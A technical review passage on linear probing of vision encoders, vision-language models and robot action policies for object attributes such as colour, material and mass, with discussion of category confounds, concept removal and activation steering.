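Small training sets may make the confound worse. When de Senneville and colleagues trained probes on 16 examples to choose among four answers, the probes got object names right 86.8% of the time but colours only 55.0%. The vision-language model itself was better at colours (90.0%) than at names (82.3%). Object identity was evidently easier than colour to learn from a few examples. A colour probe trained on a handful of yellow bananas and red strawberries might therefore learn to recognise the fruit rather than the colour.

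### Bananas in grey photographs

Most photographs of bananas show yellow ones, so a probe that predicts "yellow" could have used either the typical colour of bananas or the colour of the one in the picture.

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, from September 2026, separates the attribute of colour from the object's category by removing the visible colour. Its dataset has 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten typical colours and up to five photographs. The researchers turned the photographs grey and evened out their brightness, since brightness can hint at colour (yellow things, for example, tend to be light). They trained linear probes on five image networks and tested them on kinds of object absent from the training set.

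Always answering "white", the most common colour, would be right 14.0% of the time. On the grey photographs, probes on each network's best layer scored between 40.2% (Swin-V2) and 43.8% (DINOv2). This is about 33 to 40 points lower than on colour photographs, so most of a colour probe's success normally comes from visible colour. Brightness also helped, since DINOv2 models of four sizes scored 4 to 5 points higher on grey photographs without the evening-out step.

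Greying a picture might still leave some trace of its original colour. To check, the researchers used pairs of pictures from the Visual-CounterFact dataset, which show the same object in its usual colour and in an unusual one, such as a red strawberry and a blue one. They turned both versions grey and trained probes to predict either the colour originally shown or the object's usual colour. A probe should have been able to recover "blue" from the altered strawberry if traces of visible colour had survived, and "red" from both versions if the remaining information came from the kind of object.

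The probe for the altered colour was barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer. The probes for typical colour clearly exceeded this baseline on both versions, with similar results across layers. This is good evidence that the 40% to 44% in the main experiment reflects typical colour rather than information left over from the pixels.

The researchers then tested how closely typical colour was tied to recognising the object. They trained a second probe to name the object and checked whether the predicted colour was typical of the named object, even if the name was wrong. For example, if the object probe labelled a lime as a lemon and the colour probe predicted "yellow", that counted as agreement. In the later layers of four of the networks, the probes agreed about 55% to 65% of the time. The colour probe's mistakes therefore partly follow mistakes about the object, but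 the object's exact identity doesn't fully explain the colour predictions.

After CLIP was trained as part of the vision-language model mPLUG-Owl, a linear probe's accuracy at naming objects in grey photographs fell from 64.4% to 7.0%. Accuracy for the objects' typical colour fell much less, from 43.0% to 30.8%. If the colour probe had needed to recognise the exact object, its accuracy should have dropped much closer to 14%. Both kinds of information became readable again in later parts of the model, so they had changed form rather than disappeared.

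A broader category could still explain much of the result. The study held out individual kinds of object, so lemons could be in the training set when bananas were in the test set. A probe could then learn that certain fruits tend to be yellow, even if the network had not linked bananas in particular to yellow. Repeating the experiment with the broad categories of Fircă and colleagues would show how much of the 40% to 44% remains.

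An object's typical colour also interferes when models answer questions. Three vision-language models correctly answered "grey" only 15% to 23% of the time when asked for the visible colour of objects in the grey photographs.

### Designing a test that breaks the link

For attributes that belong to a whole category, such as "used to heat food", researchers should hold out entire categories from training, preferably groups of related ones. But if only appliances heat food, holding out all appliances leaves the probe with no positive training examples. Researchers can instead hold out one appliance at a time and test the probe on it and on similar objects that lack the attribute. A probe that assigns "used to heat food" to an unseen microwave but not to an unseen refrigerator must have learned more than the category "appliance".

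Colour and material allow a stricter test, because they can vary within a category. The researcher can compare red apples with green apples, or wooden chairs with plastic ones, and check whether the probe ranks them correctly. Since the objects in each comparison belong to the same category, the probe can't use the category to rank them.

Suppose a test set contains 100 microwaves, of which 80 are white, and 100 teddy bears, of which 10 are white. A predictor that receives only the category gives every microwave a 0.8 probability of being white and every bear 0.1. Its AUROC is 0.85 over the whole test set but 0.5 within each category, because all objects in a category get the same probability. A probe on the dialogue state could therefore score 0.85 on "white" without any information about the individual object's colour. Computing the probe's AUROC within each category would reveal this.

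Another check is to test objects that go against the correlation. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), which tests image generators used as classifiers, includes fruits in natural colours and generated pictures of fruits in unnatural ones. It also pairs pictures of two objects with false descriptions that give one object the other's attribute, so a classifier can't succeed merely by detecting the attribute somewhere in the picture. The same precaution would suit the guessing game, where the state might encode "white" because of a refrigerator next to the target.

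What the probe's result shows depends on whether the unusual objects are in the training set or only in the test set. If the probe trains on yellow bananas and then outputs "yellow" for a blue one, it has learned to use the category, but the agent's state may still contain the visible colour. To find out, the researcher has to train the probe on bananas of several colours, so that the category no longer predicts the answer. Unusual pictures may also be harder for the agent to process. Using objects whose colour varies naturally, such as apples, avoids this problem.

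Every study of object attributes should also report the score of a category-only predictor. Its predicted probability that an object has an attribute is the share of training objects in the same category that have it. If a test category is absent from the training data, the predictor can use the share in the broader category instead.

Training one probe on the category alone and another on both the category and the state gives a direct measure of what the state adds. If the average loss for "white" is 0.60 bits with the category and 0.48 bits with both, the state provides about 0.12 bits of usable information about the object's colour beyond its category. When the category fully determines an attribute, the first probe's loss can fall to almost zero, so the state can add almost nothing. In that case, only a test on unseen categories can provide evidence that the state encodes the attribute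 separately from the category.

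## Testing object attributes in robot policies

A robot that follows the instruction "put the white mug on the plate" has to connect words to an object in a picture, as the guessing-game agents did, and then move the object. Most current systems that do this are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. Researchers can freeze and probe a VLA policy like any other network, but it has more hidden states to probe, and these change as the robot moves.

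### What changes when the agent acts

OpenVLA, an open policy from 2024, processes its input as a sequence of tokens, each representing a small patch of the camera image or a piece of a word. Its 32 layers and the input layer give 33 hidden states per token, each with 4,096 numbers. At every step, the policy outputs seven numbers that specify how to move and rotate the robot's hand and whether to open or close its gripper.

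Besides a layer, the researcher has to choose a stream, meaning the tokens for one kind of input or output. A probe on the word "mug" in the instruction mainly tests what the policy associates with the name. A probe on the image patches tests what the policy has extracted from the image, and a probe on the action tokens tests what is still readable where the policy produces the movement. Some policies, such as π0, have a separate network for movements, called an action expert. This network refines random noise into a movement over several steps, each with its own hidden states.

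A guessing-game agent has one dialogue state after the last answer, but a robot policy has a new state for every camera frame it processes. A mug stays ceramic throughout a task, but the policy may move it from the table to the gripper between frames. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared how well linear probes predicted the current and future heights of two mugs in OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was 0.96 and 0.97 for the current heights, but 0.64 and 0.62 for the heights after the next eight movements. It rose to 0.95 and 0.96 when the probes also received the planned movements. The researcher therefore has to specify which moment the label describes for any attribute that can change.

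### Questions for exploring agents

Researchers probed moving agents for colour before VLA policies existed. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) put simulated agents in an L-shaped room with objects of 50 kinds, such as chairs and teddies, in ten colours. Each agent saw the room in first person and got a reward of 1 whenever it reached an object it had not yet visited. Once it had visited them all, the rewards reset. Each episode lasted 30 seconds.

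All the agents had an LSTM memory. One learned from the rewards alone. Another, called CPC|A, also learned to tell real future camera frames from false ones, and one called SimCore learned to generate future frames pixel by pixel.

The probe was a second network that started from the agent's hidden state at the end of the episode, read a question such as "What shape is the red object?" ("shape" meaning the kind of object) and gave a one-word answer. During training, Das and colleagues blocked the gradients, the signals that adjust a network's weights, from flowing back into the agent, so the probe learned to answer questions while the agent learned only to explore. The object might be out of view by the end of an episode, in which case the agent could supply its colour only from memory.

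| Agent | Kind of object (%) | Colour (%) | Colour of an object near another (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no picture | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Rewards alone | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| CPC\|A | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| SimCore | 72 | 81 | 59 |
| Gradients allowed into the agent | 96 | 81 | 72 |

The agent trained on rewards alone explored well and visited every object more than once, but the probe predicted colours from its state no better than from the question alone. This result shows more clearly than the guessing game that an agent can do its task without encoding attributes in a form the probe can read. The agent earns the same reward for reaching a chair whatever its colour, whereas SimCore has to predict future pixels, which it can hardly do without tracking colours.

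Two features of the design make the colour result convincing. The room generator chose each object's colour independently of its kind, so a probe could not infer the colour from the kind. The probe was also powerful enough to make a negative result informative. Its accuracy on SimCore rose as Das and colleagues let it run for more steps, up to 12, but extra steps didn't help with the agent trained on rewards alone. However, a probe this powerful may compute part of the answer itself, so 81% accuracy doesn't show how easily a linear probe could read the colour.

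Das and colleagues also left some combinations of colour and object type out of the probe's training. For example, a probe trained on blue cars and green tables might have to identify a blue table. The probe's accuracy was lower on new combinations than on familiar ones but well above chance, so it had not simply memorised pairs.

### Object and action states in OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, applied diagnostic classifiers to OpenVLA, a VLA policy. They wanted to monitor a robot by translating the model's hidden states into statements that a separate reasoning program could check against rules, such as that a bowl cannot be on the plate and inside the drawer at once.

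Lu and colleagues used ten tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In each, the robot picks up a black bowl from a particular place and puts it on a plate. They recorded five successful episodes per task and labelled every frame automatically. Most of the 224 object labels described relations, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and a few described properties, such as whether a drawer is open. Another 12 labels described the action, such as whether the robot has grasped the bowl. They trained one linear probe for object states and one for action states at each of the model's 33 layers, 66 in total.

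Accuracy was above 0.90 for both object states and action states in most layers. Lu and colleagues did not find the pattern they had expected, in which object states would be most readable in early layers and action states in later ones.

An accuracy of 0.90 means little without the label frequencies. The researchers dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the frames but did not balance the rest, so always answering "false" could still score above 0.90 on a rare statement. But label frequency can't explain all of the accuracy, because probes on the input layer could also have learned to give the most common answer, and they did much worse. The later layers must therefore supply something useful to the probes.

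The classifiers may be detecting only which task the robot is doing and how far it has got. Lu and colleagues kept each episode entirely in training or entirely in testing, which prevents neighbouring frames from appearing in both sets. But there were only 50 episodes, and all objects except the two bowls started in the same places in every task, so a test episode would usually closely resemble some of the training episodes. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the classification much easier and may have hidden differences between layers.

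*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) gives an idea of how much familiar tasks can raise probe scores, although it probes policies for the value of a situation (roughly, how promising it is for completing the task) rather than for object attributes. For OpenVLA, the best R² was 0.76 on new demonstrations of familiar tasks and 0.55 on new tasks. A random projection, which involves no learning, reached 0.56 and 0.39, respectively.

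Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, tested the shortcut by moving an object while keeping the robot still. On ordinary recordings of a robot opening a drawer, a linear probe on OpenVLA predicted the drawer's position with an average error of 3.9 mm. They then set the drawer to six positions for each of four robot poses, and the error rose to 75.9 mm. To see how strongly the probe responded, they calculated a gain:

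gain = change in the predicted position / change in the actual position

For the drawer, the probe's gain (the change in its prediction divided by the actual change) averaged 0.15, compared with 1 for a perfect probe. When the drawer opened by 160 mm, the prediction moved by only about 24 mm. The gain for a faucet's angle was 0.05. On ordinary recordings, the time and the robot's pose alone predicted both objects' positions accurately, so the probe could have relied on such cues.

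Some of the error may arise because these artificial scenes combine drawer positions and robot poses that did not occur together in the probe's training data. When Kim and colleagues trained probes on 36 such scenes instead of 36 ordinary ones, the errors on the artificial scenes fell, which suggests that the states contain more information about the objects than the original probes used. The contrast also did not appear for a mug that could move freely, where the probe was inaccurate even on ordinary recordings. Still, the drawer task is similar enough to those of Lu and colleagues that the same explanation could apply to their result. The experiment by Lu and colleagues shows that object states can be predicted in familiar episodes, but not that the probes respond to the objects themselves. It also provides no evidence about colour or material, which were not among the labels.

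### Twelve properties in seven policies

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) is the broadest test of object attributes so far. It covers seven policies (OpenVLA, π0, π0.5, π0-FAST, SmolVLA, VLA-JEPA and GR00T-N1.7) and uses 200 objects from OXE and 88 from DROID, two large collections of robot recordings.

Xu obtained labels for twelve properties from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model that received only the objects' names. Five properties are categorical: category, material, usual location, colour and whether people throw the object away after use. For these, GPT-4.1 chose from a fixed list. The other seven are ordered: mass, fragility, deformability, friction, size, price and how strongly people associate the object with making a sound. For these, GPT-4.1 compared every pair of objects in both orders, which takes 39,800 questions per property for 200 objects.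 A Bradley-Terry model turned the answers into scores, where the difference between two objects' scores predicts which one wins the comparison.

For each object, Xu took a frame 30% of the way through an episode and gave the policy the instruction to pick the object up. Averaging the hidden states within a stream produced one vector x per layer. The probe for a categorical property gives every class a score and picks the highest:

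predicted class = the class c with the highest value of (Wx + b)_c

The probe for an ordered property compares two objects, i and j:

h = w · (xᵢ − xⱼ) + b

If h is above zero, the probe ranks i higher. In effect, it places all objects along a single line and compares their positions. For example, the made-up vectors (0.9, 0.2) for a frying pan and (0.3, 0.4) for a sponge differ by (0.6, −0.2). With weights (2, −1) and b = 0, h is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × (−0.2) = 1.4, so the probe ranks the pan as heavier.

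Xu trained on 80% of the objects and tested on the rest, so the probes never trained on the test objects. The measure was balanced accuracy minus chance, where chance is 1/K for a property with K classes and 0.5 for an ordered one. On average, all twelve properties were above chance in every stream. The object's name was the most readable stream for ten of them, and the action tokens were the least readable for eight. These are some of the scores from the name:

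| Property | Type | Score above chance | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | categorical | +0.41 | 1 − 1/K |
| Material | categorical | +0.37 | 1 − 1/K |
| Sound | ordered | +0.31 | 0.5 |
| Price | ordered | +0.30 | 0.5 |
| Mass | ordered | +0.19 | 0.5 |
| Fragility | ordered | +0.19 | 0.5 |

Xu concludes that physical properties such as mass are less decodable than non-physical ones such as category and material. But scores above chance aren't comparable between ordered and categorical properties, because an ordered property can exceed chance by at most 0.5, while a categorical one with ten classes can exceed it by 0.9. Sound reaches 62% of its maximum possible gain over chance, and price reaches 60%. If material has three or more classes, it reaches at most 56%, which is lower than both.

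Mass can still be compared with sound and price, because all three are ordered and have the same chance level and ceiling. The probes ranked 81% of pairs correctly for sound, 80% for price and only 69% for mass. Noisier labels for mass could explain part of the difference, since GPT-4.1's comparisons agreed with human reference data 96% of the time for sound and about 84% for mass. Xu had no reference data for price.

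Another possible explanation is that the probes do better on sound than on mass because sound follows object category more closely. Xu held out individual objects rather than whole categories, so a probe could learn that appliances make noise and apply this to an unseen blender. Category is a weaker guide to mass, since fruit includes both grapes and watermelons. The better results on sound may therefore not mean that the policies encode sound separately from category. Holding out whole categories, as Fircă and colleagues did, would test this.

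The labels for colour and material describe what is typical of an object with that name. If GPT-4.1 gives "white" as the typical colour of a mug and the robot is holding a blue one, a probe that correctly reads "blue" from the camera stream is marked wrong. The test therefore measures general knowledge about objects, as the abstract attributes in the guessing game do, and doesn't show whether a policy encodes the colour of the object in front of the robot. There was also no human reference data to confirm GPT-4.1's colour labels.

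### What robot training does to the attributes

Xu also probed the vision-language model that each policy started from. After robot training, scores from the object's name were lower for 11 of the 12 properties. Three of the four largest drops were for fragility (0.10), mass (0.08) and deformability (0.07). In the main camera stream, scores rose by 0.02 on average, and by 0.08 for mass. The drop in the name score for mass is surprising, because practice at lifting things might be expected to strengthen the link between an object's name and its weight. Some of the information may have moved to other streams or into a form that a linear probe can't detect.

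Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, found a similar weakness without relying on probes alone. They had robot policies answer questions by placing a cube on one of two pictures, so guessing succeeds about half the time. All the policies got 82% to 91% of the questions about visible colour right, but most were close to chance on questions about other attributes and about an object's condition. Magma, which was trained on image-and-text tasks along with robot data, did best on these, with 63% for other attributes and 59% for condition.

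OpenVLA scored 89% on colour and 51% on attributes, compared with 96% and 59% for Prismatic, its base model. The comparison is rough because the base models stated in text where they saw the right picture, and the answer format affects scores a good deal. PaliGemma scored only 47% on colour when answering in text, while π0, which is based on it, scored 86% by moving the cube.

Kachaev and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict which side held the right answer to questions about attributes, condition, emotion and counting. For π0, probe accuracy was 65.0% at the best layer of the vision-language part and 55.4% at the best layer of the action part. For OpenVLA, the drop was smaller, from 68.7% to 64.6%. These drops and Xu's low scores for action tokens suggest that some of the information becomes harder to decode as the policy turns its input into movement.

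### Which properties shape the distances

A probe searches for the direction that best predicts a property, even if that direction accounts for very little of the difference between two hidden states. Xu therefore also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which has no weights to train and tests whether objects with similar properties have similar vectors overall.

For every pair of objects, one list gives the distance between their vectors, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The other gives their difference on the property:

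difference = |sᵢ − sⱼ| for an ordered property with scores s

difference = 0 for the same label and 1 for different labels, for a categorical property

The RSA score is the rank correlation between the two lists. If pans and kettles have similar vectors and similar masses, and sponges differ from them in both vector and mass, the score for mass is high. A score near zero means the distances between the vectors have no such relation to the property.

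For the object's name, location scored highest at 0.29, followed by material at 0.28, while no physical property exceeded 0.21. Location and material scored highest even though they are categorical, which limits their possible scores. A list of zeros and ones can have a correlation of at most about 0.87 with a finely graded ranking.

Price scored highest in the camera streams, at 0.28 for the main camera and 0.31 for the wrist camera. It is hard to see why a policy would organise its states by price, so a visual feature correlated with price may be responsible. Fragility scored zero or below in the camera and action streams, although probes could decode it from all of them. All these figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each property.

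Robot training barely changed the order of the properties. The rank correlation between the original models and the policies was 0.91 for names and 0.97 for images. Further training on LIBERO did not make the physical properties more prominent either, but that comparison used only 13 objects.

### Do the policies lift heavy objects differently?

A policy may encode a property without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) could decode which object an instruction named from policies that usually went for a different one. Xu examined whether this happens with mass in six of the seven policies, all except GR00T-N1.7.

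LIBERO gives every object a tenth of the density of water, so a carton of milk weighs 31.7 g. Xu made containers as heavy as they would be when full, which brought the carton to 308.9 g. In 13 tasks with closed containers, the only sign of the change was in the instruction, which specified the "full carton of milk". Two controls kept the original mass but replaced "the milk" in the instruction with the "carton of milk" or the "empty carton of milk". In ten tasks with open mugs and bowls, the instruction stayed the same and the picture showed coffee or soup inside. Each policy attempted each task 20 times per condition.

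With the "full" instruction and the heavier object, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% and OpenVLA's from 81% to 49%. Most of the drop came from rewording the instructions, which lowered success rates nearly as much at the original weight. The heavier object lowered no policy's success rate by more than 8 points compared with the "empty" condition. π0.5 and VLA-JEPA stayed within 5 points of their original rates throughout.

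With visible contents, all six policies did worse. π0-FAST fell from 93% to 74% and π0.5 from 90% to 77%. Xu did not test the visible contents and the added mass separately, so either could have caused these drops.

To find out whether the policies changed their movements, Xu compared the ten commands that followed each grasp. People lift heavier objects more slowly, so a policy that takes mass into account might do the same. The measure was a ratio:

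R = average distance between original and changed runs / average distance between runs of the same condition

If two runs of the same condition differ by 4 mm on average, and an original run differs from a changed one by 6 mm, R is 1.5. A value of 1 means that the change made no more difference than repeating the task. For vertical movement, the results were:

| Policy | Reworded name | "Empty" | "Full", heavier | Visible contents, heavier |
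|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| π0-FAST | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| VLA-JEPA | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| π0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| OpenVLA | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| π0 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

SmolVLA lifted more slowly after every rewording of the instruction, even when the instruction called the container empty, so it was responding to the words rather than the weight they implied. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted faster in response to the visible contents, whereas people lift more slowly.

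Values of R near 1 rule out large adjustments but not small ones. If a policy slowed its lift by 30% of the standard deviation between runs, R would rise only to about 1.02. The test also measures what a policy plans from words and pictures, not how it reacts to the load. π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA plan 50 movements at a time, and Xu kept only episodes in which they planned all ten commands before sensing the weight. Xu suspects the training data are the cause, because demonstrations mainly record whether a task succeeded, and one way of lifting may have worked for nearly everything in them.

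Sometimes a policy cannot infer an object's mass in advance. In *PhyDEX*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2026) had a robot throw three identical-looking cubes into a basket: a standard cube, one with a metal insert near a corner, and a hollow one thrown with slippery tape on the gripper. GR00T N1.7, which relies on cameras, succeeded in 16%, 12% and 4% of its throws, respectively. ForceVLA, which also has a force sensor at the wrist, succeeded in 58%, 56% and 40%. The two policies differ in other ways too, so the sensor may not explain the whole gap. In simulation, giving the policies each object's true mass, centre of mass and friction as an extra input raised success by 12.5 percentage points for GR00T N1.7 and 24 for ForceVLA, so even the policy with the sensor had lacked information it could use.

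## Testing whether the agent uses the attribute

A probe can decode an attribute from an agent's hidden state even when the attribute has no effect on what the agent does. This may be true of mass, which probes could decode from robot policies that did not lift heavier containers more slowly. According to Belinkov, researchers have taken good probe scores as a sign of high-quality representations or easily extractable information, among other things, but it is less obvious what a good score implies. Below, an agent "uses" an attribute if changing the attribute in its hidden state changes its behaviour.

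### How a state can carry information that has no effect

The Guesser in GuessWhat?! scores each candidate j by the dot product of the dialogue state h and the candidate's vector rⱼ. Suppose a probe reads "white" along a direction v. Adding an amount a of v to the state changes each score as follows:

change in the score of candidate j = a (v · rⱼ)

If v · rⱼ is the same for every candidate, all the scores change by the same amount. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 might become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the softmax would still give 67%, 24% and 9%. A probe could decode "white" perfectly from this state, although whiteness has no effect on the guess.

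The dot products may also differ between categories. Many refrigerators are white, so training might give them vectors that match v better than teddy bears' vectors do. Whiteness would then raise a refrigerator's score by acting as a clue to its category. It couldn't help the Guesser choose a white microwave over a black one, because the candidates' vectors contain no colour. In GDSE, the question generator receives the same state, so colour might affect the next question without affecting the guess. A claim that an agent uses an attribute should therefore specify what the agent uses it for.

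Training rewards networks for doing the task, so they can keep such unused information if it does no harm. Ravichander and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) on networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could decode linguistic properties from these networks even when the task did not require them. A similar test for the guessing game would be to train an agent on games in which colour never helps to find the target, and then probe it for colour. A good score is quite possible, since the agent's ready-made image features already contain information about colour.

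### Removing the attribute

The most direct test is to delete the attribute from the state and see whether the agent does worse. Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), introduced this method for language models. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets it out in four steps, which for "white" in the guessing game would be:

1. Train a probe to confirm that the dialogue state contains "white".
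2. Remove "white" from the state and check whether the Guesser picks the right object less often.
3. Remove the same amount of random information and check that accuracy drops less.
4. Give the agent the colour explicitly and check that accuracy returns to near its original level.

If w is the vector of the probe's weights, this projection removes its direction:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

The toy agent's state after the game about the white microwave was (0.9, −0.2, 0.4), and the probe's weights were 2, 0 and −1. Since w · h is 1.4 and w · w is 5, the formula subtracts 0.28 times the weights and leaves (0.34, −0.2, 0.68). The same calculation turns the brown bear's state of (0.1, 0.8, 0.6) into (0.26, 0.8, 0.52). The weighted sum is now 0 for both, so the probe gives both objects the same score, its constant of −0.5.

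But the second number is still −0.2 for the microwave and 0.8 for the bear, so a new probe could separate them easily. Elazar and colleagues therefore used INLP, which trains a new probe on what is left, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats until linear probes fail. Each round also removes a little of any other information that lies along the same direction. The 2025 paper proposes two more precise methods. Mean projection removes the single direction that joins the average state for white objects to the average for other objects. LEACE removes all linearly readable information about the attribute while changing the states as little as possible.

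Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. They found that a high probe score did not mean BERT used the property for its predictions. When the 2025 paper repeated the experiments with INLP, the numbers differed, but the overall conclusion was the same.

The comparison with a random direction is fairer if the random change to the state is the same size as the change made by removing the probe's direction. In a state of 512 numbers, a random direction carries on average 1/512, or 0.2%, of the state's squared length, while the probe's direction may carry much more. Removing the probe's direction could therefore do more damage simply because it changes the state more.

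### How removal misleads

Probes also pick up features that are correlated with the attribute. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar and colleagues tested a probe under the most favourable conditions possible for learning only the intended concept. The probe still gave some weight to other features, so removing its direction would affect those features as well.

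Suppose an agent's state has two numbers, one for "white" and one for "appliance". Many white things in the training games are appliances, so the probe for "white" learns a weight of 3 on the first number and 1 on the second. A white microwave has the state (1, 1). Removing the probe's direction changes this to (−0.2, 0.6), which lowers the "appliance" number as well as the "white" one. A Guesser that relies only on the "appliance" number will now pick the microwave less often, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it was using the colour.

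The removal has damaged the category and left some of the colour. A black microwave starts at (0, 1) and ends at (−0.3, 0.9), so its state still differs from the white one's.

Removing random directions would not expose this mistake, because few random directions in a large state overlap much with "appliance". Restoring the colour might expose it, since telling the agent that the object is white does not fully repair its information about appliances. Running other probes after the removal also helps. If a probe for the category has become less accurate, the loss of category information could have caused the drop in the agent's performance.

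A removal test can also fail to detect an attribute that the agent uses. The information may survive in a nonlinear form, or the agent may hold a second copy in a part the researcher didn't change. The task may also be too easy to show the effect. In a picture with one microwave and no other appliances, the Guesser can find the target without knowing its colour, so the test should use games in which the Guesser needs colour to tell the candidates apart.

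### Arrows that a model can't read

Removal is also of limited use when the model already fails at the task. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* tested Qwen3-VL-8B on simple diagrams with five labelled nodes and arrows between them. The model correctly named the colour of node A 95.5% of the time, but the direction of an arrow only 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Linear probes nevertheless decoded the arrow's direction above chance from some of the model's hidden states. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the model may have the information but have difficulty using it.

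The evidence for arrows is weaker than this conclusion suggests. An aspect of the diagram counted as decodable if a probe beat chance, and the score for each layer came from whichever position did best on the test diagrams. A test set for arrow direction has 200 diagrams, so the accuracy of a probe that only guesses will vary by about 3.5 percentage points around 50%. The best of a hundred guessing probes would reach about 59% by luck. The probes for arrows stayed close to chance throughout the part of the model that processes the image.

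To test whether the agent uses the attribute, the researchers substituted an average state for the hidden state at every position where the probe beat chance. They compared the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from doing the same at an equal number of random positions. For node shape, accuracy fell by up to 55.7 points more than in this control. For arrow direction, the difference was between −0.6 and +1.8 points, but we can conclude very little from this because accuracy was already near chance and could hardly fall.

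Even the clear result for shape doesn't establish that the model uses shape. Replacing a whole state removes everything it contains, perhaps including the letter that marks the node as A. The experiment shows only that the model depends on some information at those positions.

In their pilot experiments, which probed separate patches of an image, some probes for the colour of node A were right every time on patches that showed a coloured node, because they read the colour there without finding node A. The researchers solved this by adding diagrams without a node A, for which the right answer was "not present". A patch probe for the colour of a mug could have the same flaw if its training pictures always contain a mug.

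### Pushing the state towards another value

Instead of deleting an attribute, a researcher can replace it. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* does this for colour in versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. With v_A and v_B as directions of length 1 for the old colour and the new one, each image vector h becomes:

h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

The first two terms are the removal formula, and the third adds the same amount along the new colour's direction. For example, if the first of three numbers represents red and the second represents blue, replacing red with blue changes the vector (3, 0, 1) to (0, 3, 1).

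Savietto and colleagues found the directions from artificial pictures of coloured shapes, then tried them on 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours. For each photograph, they steered the model towards each of the five other colours in turn and asked for the object's colour, making 300 attempts per model. In one example, Qwen described a red rose as blue.

The researchers compared probe directions with average directions, or centroids. A colour's centroid is the mean vector for that colour minus the mean over all colours. They also tried a compromise between the two, keeping only the part of each probe's direction that fitted a simple structure of separate colours and shapes.

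| Source of the direction | Qwen (%) | InternVL (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Probe, restricted to the colour-and-shape structure | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| Average | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |

The probes had detected colours in new artificial pictures almost perfectly, yet their directions changed the answer in only 3.7% of attempts on two of the models. The averages show that Qwen and Gemma do use colour information from the image, but if the researchers had tried only the probes, they might have concluded the opposite.

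A direction that is good for detecting an attribute can be bad for changing it, because a probe also has to cancel out unrelated features. Suppose the first number in a state is the object's blueness plus five times the brightness of the room, and the second is the brightness alone. A probe recovers the blueness with the weights 1 and −5. A push of length 1 in that direction raises the first number by about 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.98, which darkens the room. If blue objects and other objects appear in equally bright rooms, the average difference between their states is (1, 0), and a push in that direction changes only the blueness. Savietto and colleagues give a related explanation, that probes learn shortcuts that separate the training pictures but do not match how the model works.

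A successful push shows that a direction can control the answer, but a strong enough push might do so through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Setting the push's strength from the state itself, as the formula does, reduces this risk. Researchers should still compare the result with random pushes of the same length and check that other answers stay the same.

Savietto and colleagues ran a stricter test of this kind on artificial pictures with several objects. An attempt to turn a red square into a blue triangle counted as a success only if the model reported the triangle, stopped reporting the square and still reported a third object correctly. The average directions succeeded in 78.1% of attempts on Qwen, 75.3% on Gemma and 35.9% on InternVL. The probes' directions succeeded in at most 2% of attempts.

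### Using the model's own answer as the probe

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (November 2026) starts from the model's answer instead of labels. De Senneville and colleagues point out that the part of a vision-language model that answers questions about a picture is already a classifier for attributes. Their method approximates that part with a linear probe.

The researcher picks a question, such as which word best describes the object's material, and measures how much each number in the object's image vector affects the score of each possible answer. If raising one number by 0.01 raises the score of "ceramic" by 0.02, that number gets a weight of 2 for "ceramic". Averaging such weights over a few images gives a table J, and the score of an answer t is:

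zₜ = wₜ · J(v − v₀)

Here v is the object's image vector, v₀ is the average over the example images, and wₜ is the model's output vector for the word t. The method needs a few example images but no labels, and it can score words that did not come up in those images.

The test used Qwen3-VL-4B and the four most common colours, materials and object names, with 16 examples of each. In the table, agreement is how often the probe gives the same answer as the model. Steering success is how often shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction produces the intended answer.

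| | Colour (%) | Material (%) | Object name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, ordinary probe | 54.5 | 64.8 | 81.5 |
| Agreement, Decoder-as-a-Probe | 73.8 | 82.2 | 75.0 |
| Steering success, ordinary probe | 26.0 | 22.5 | 9.7 |
| Steering success, Decoder-as-a-Probe | 83.5 | 82.2 | 43.8 |

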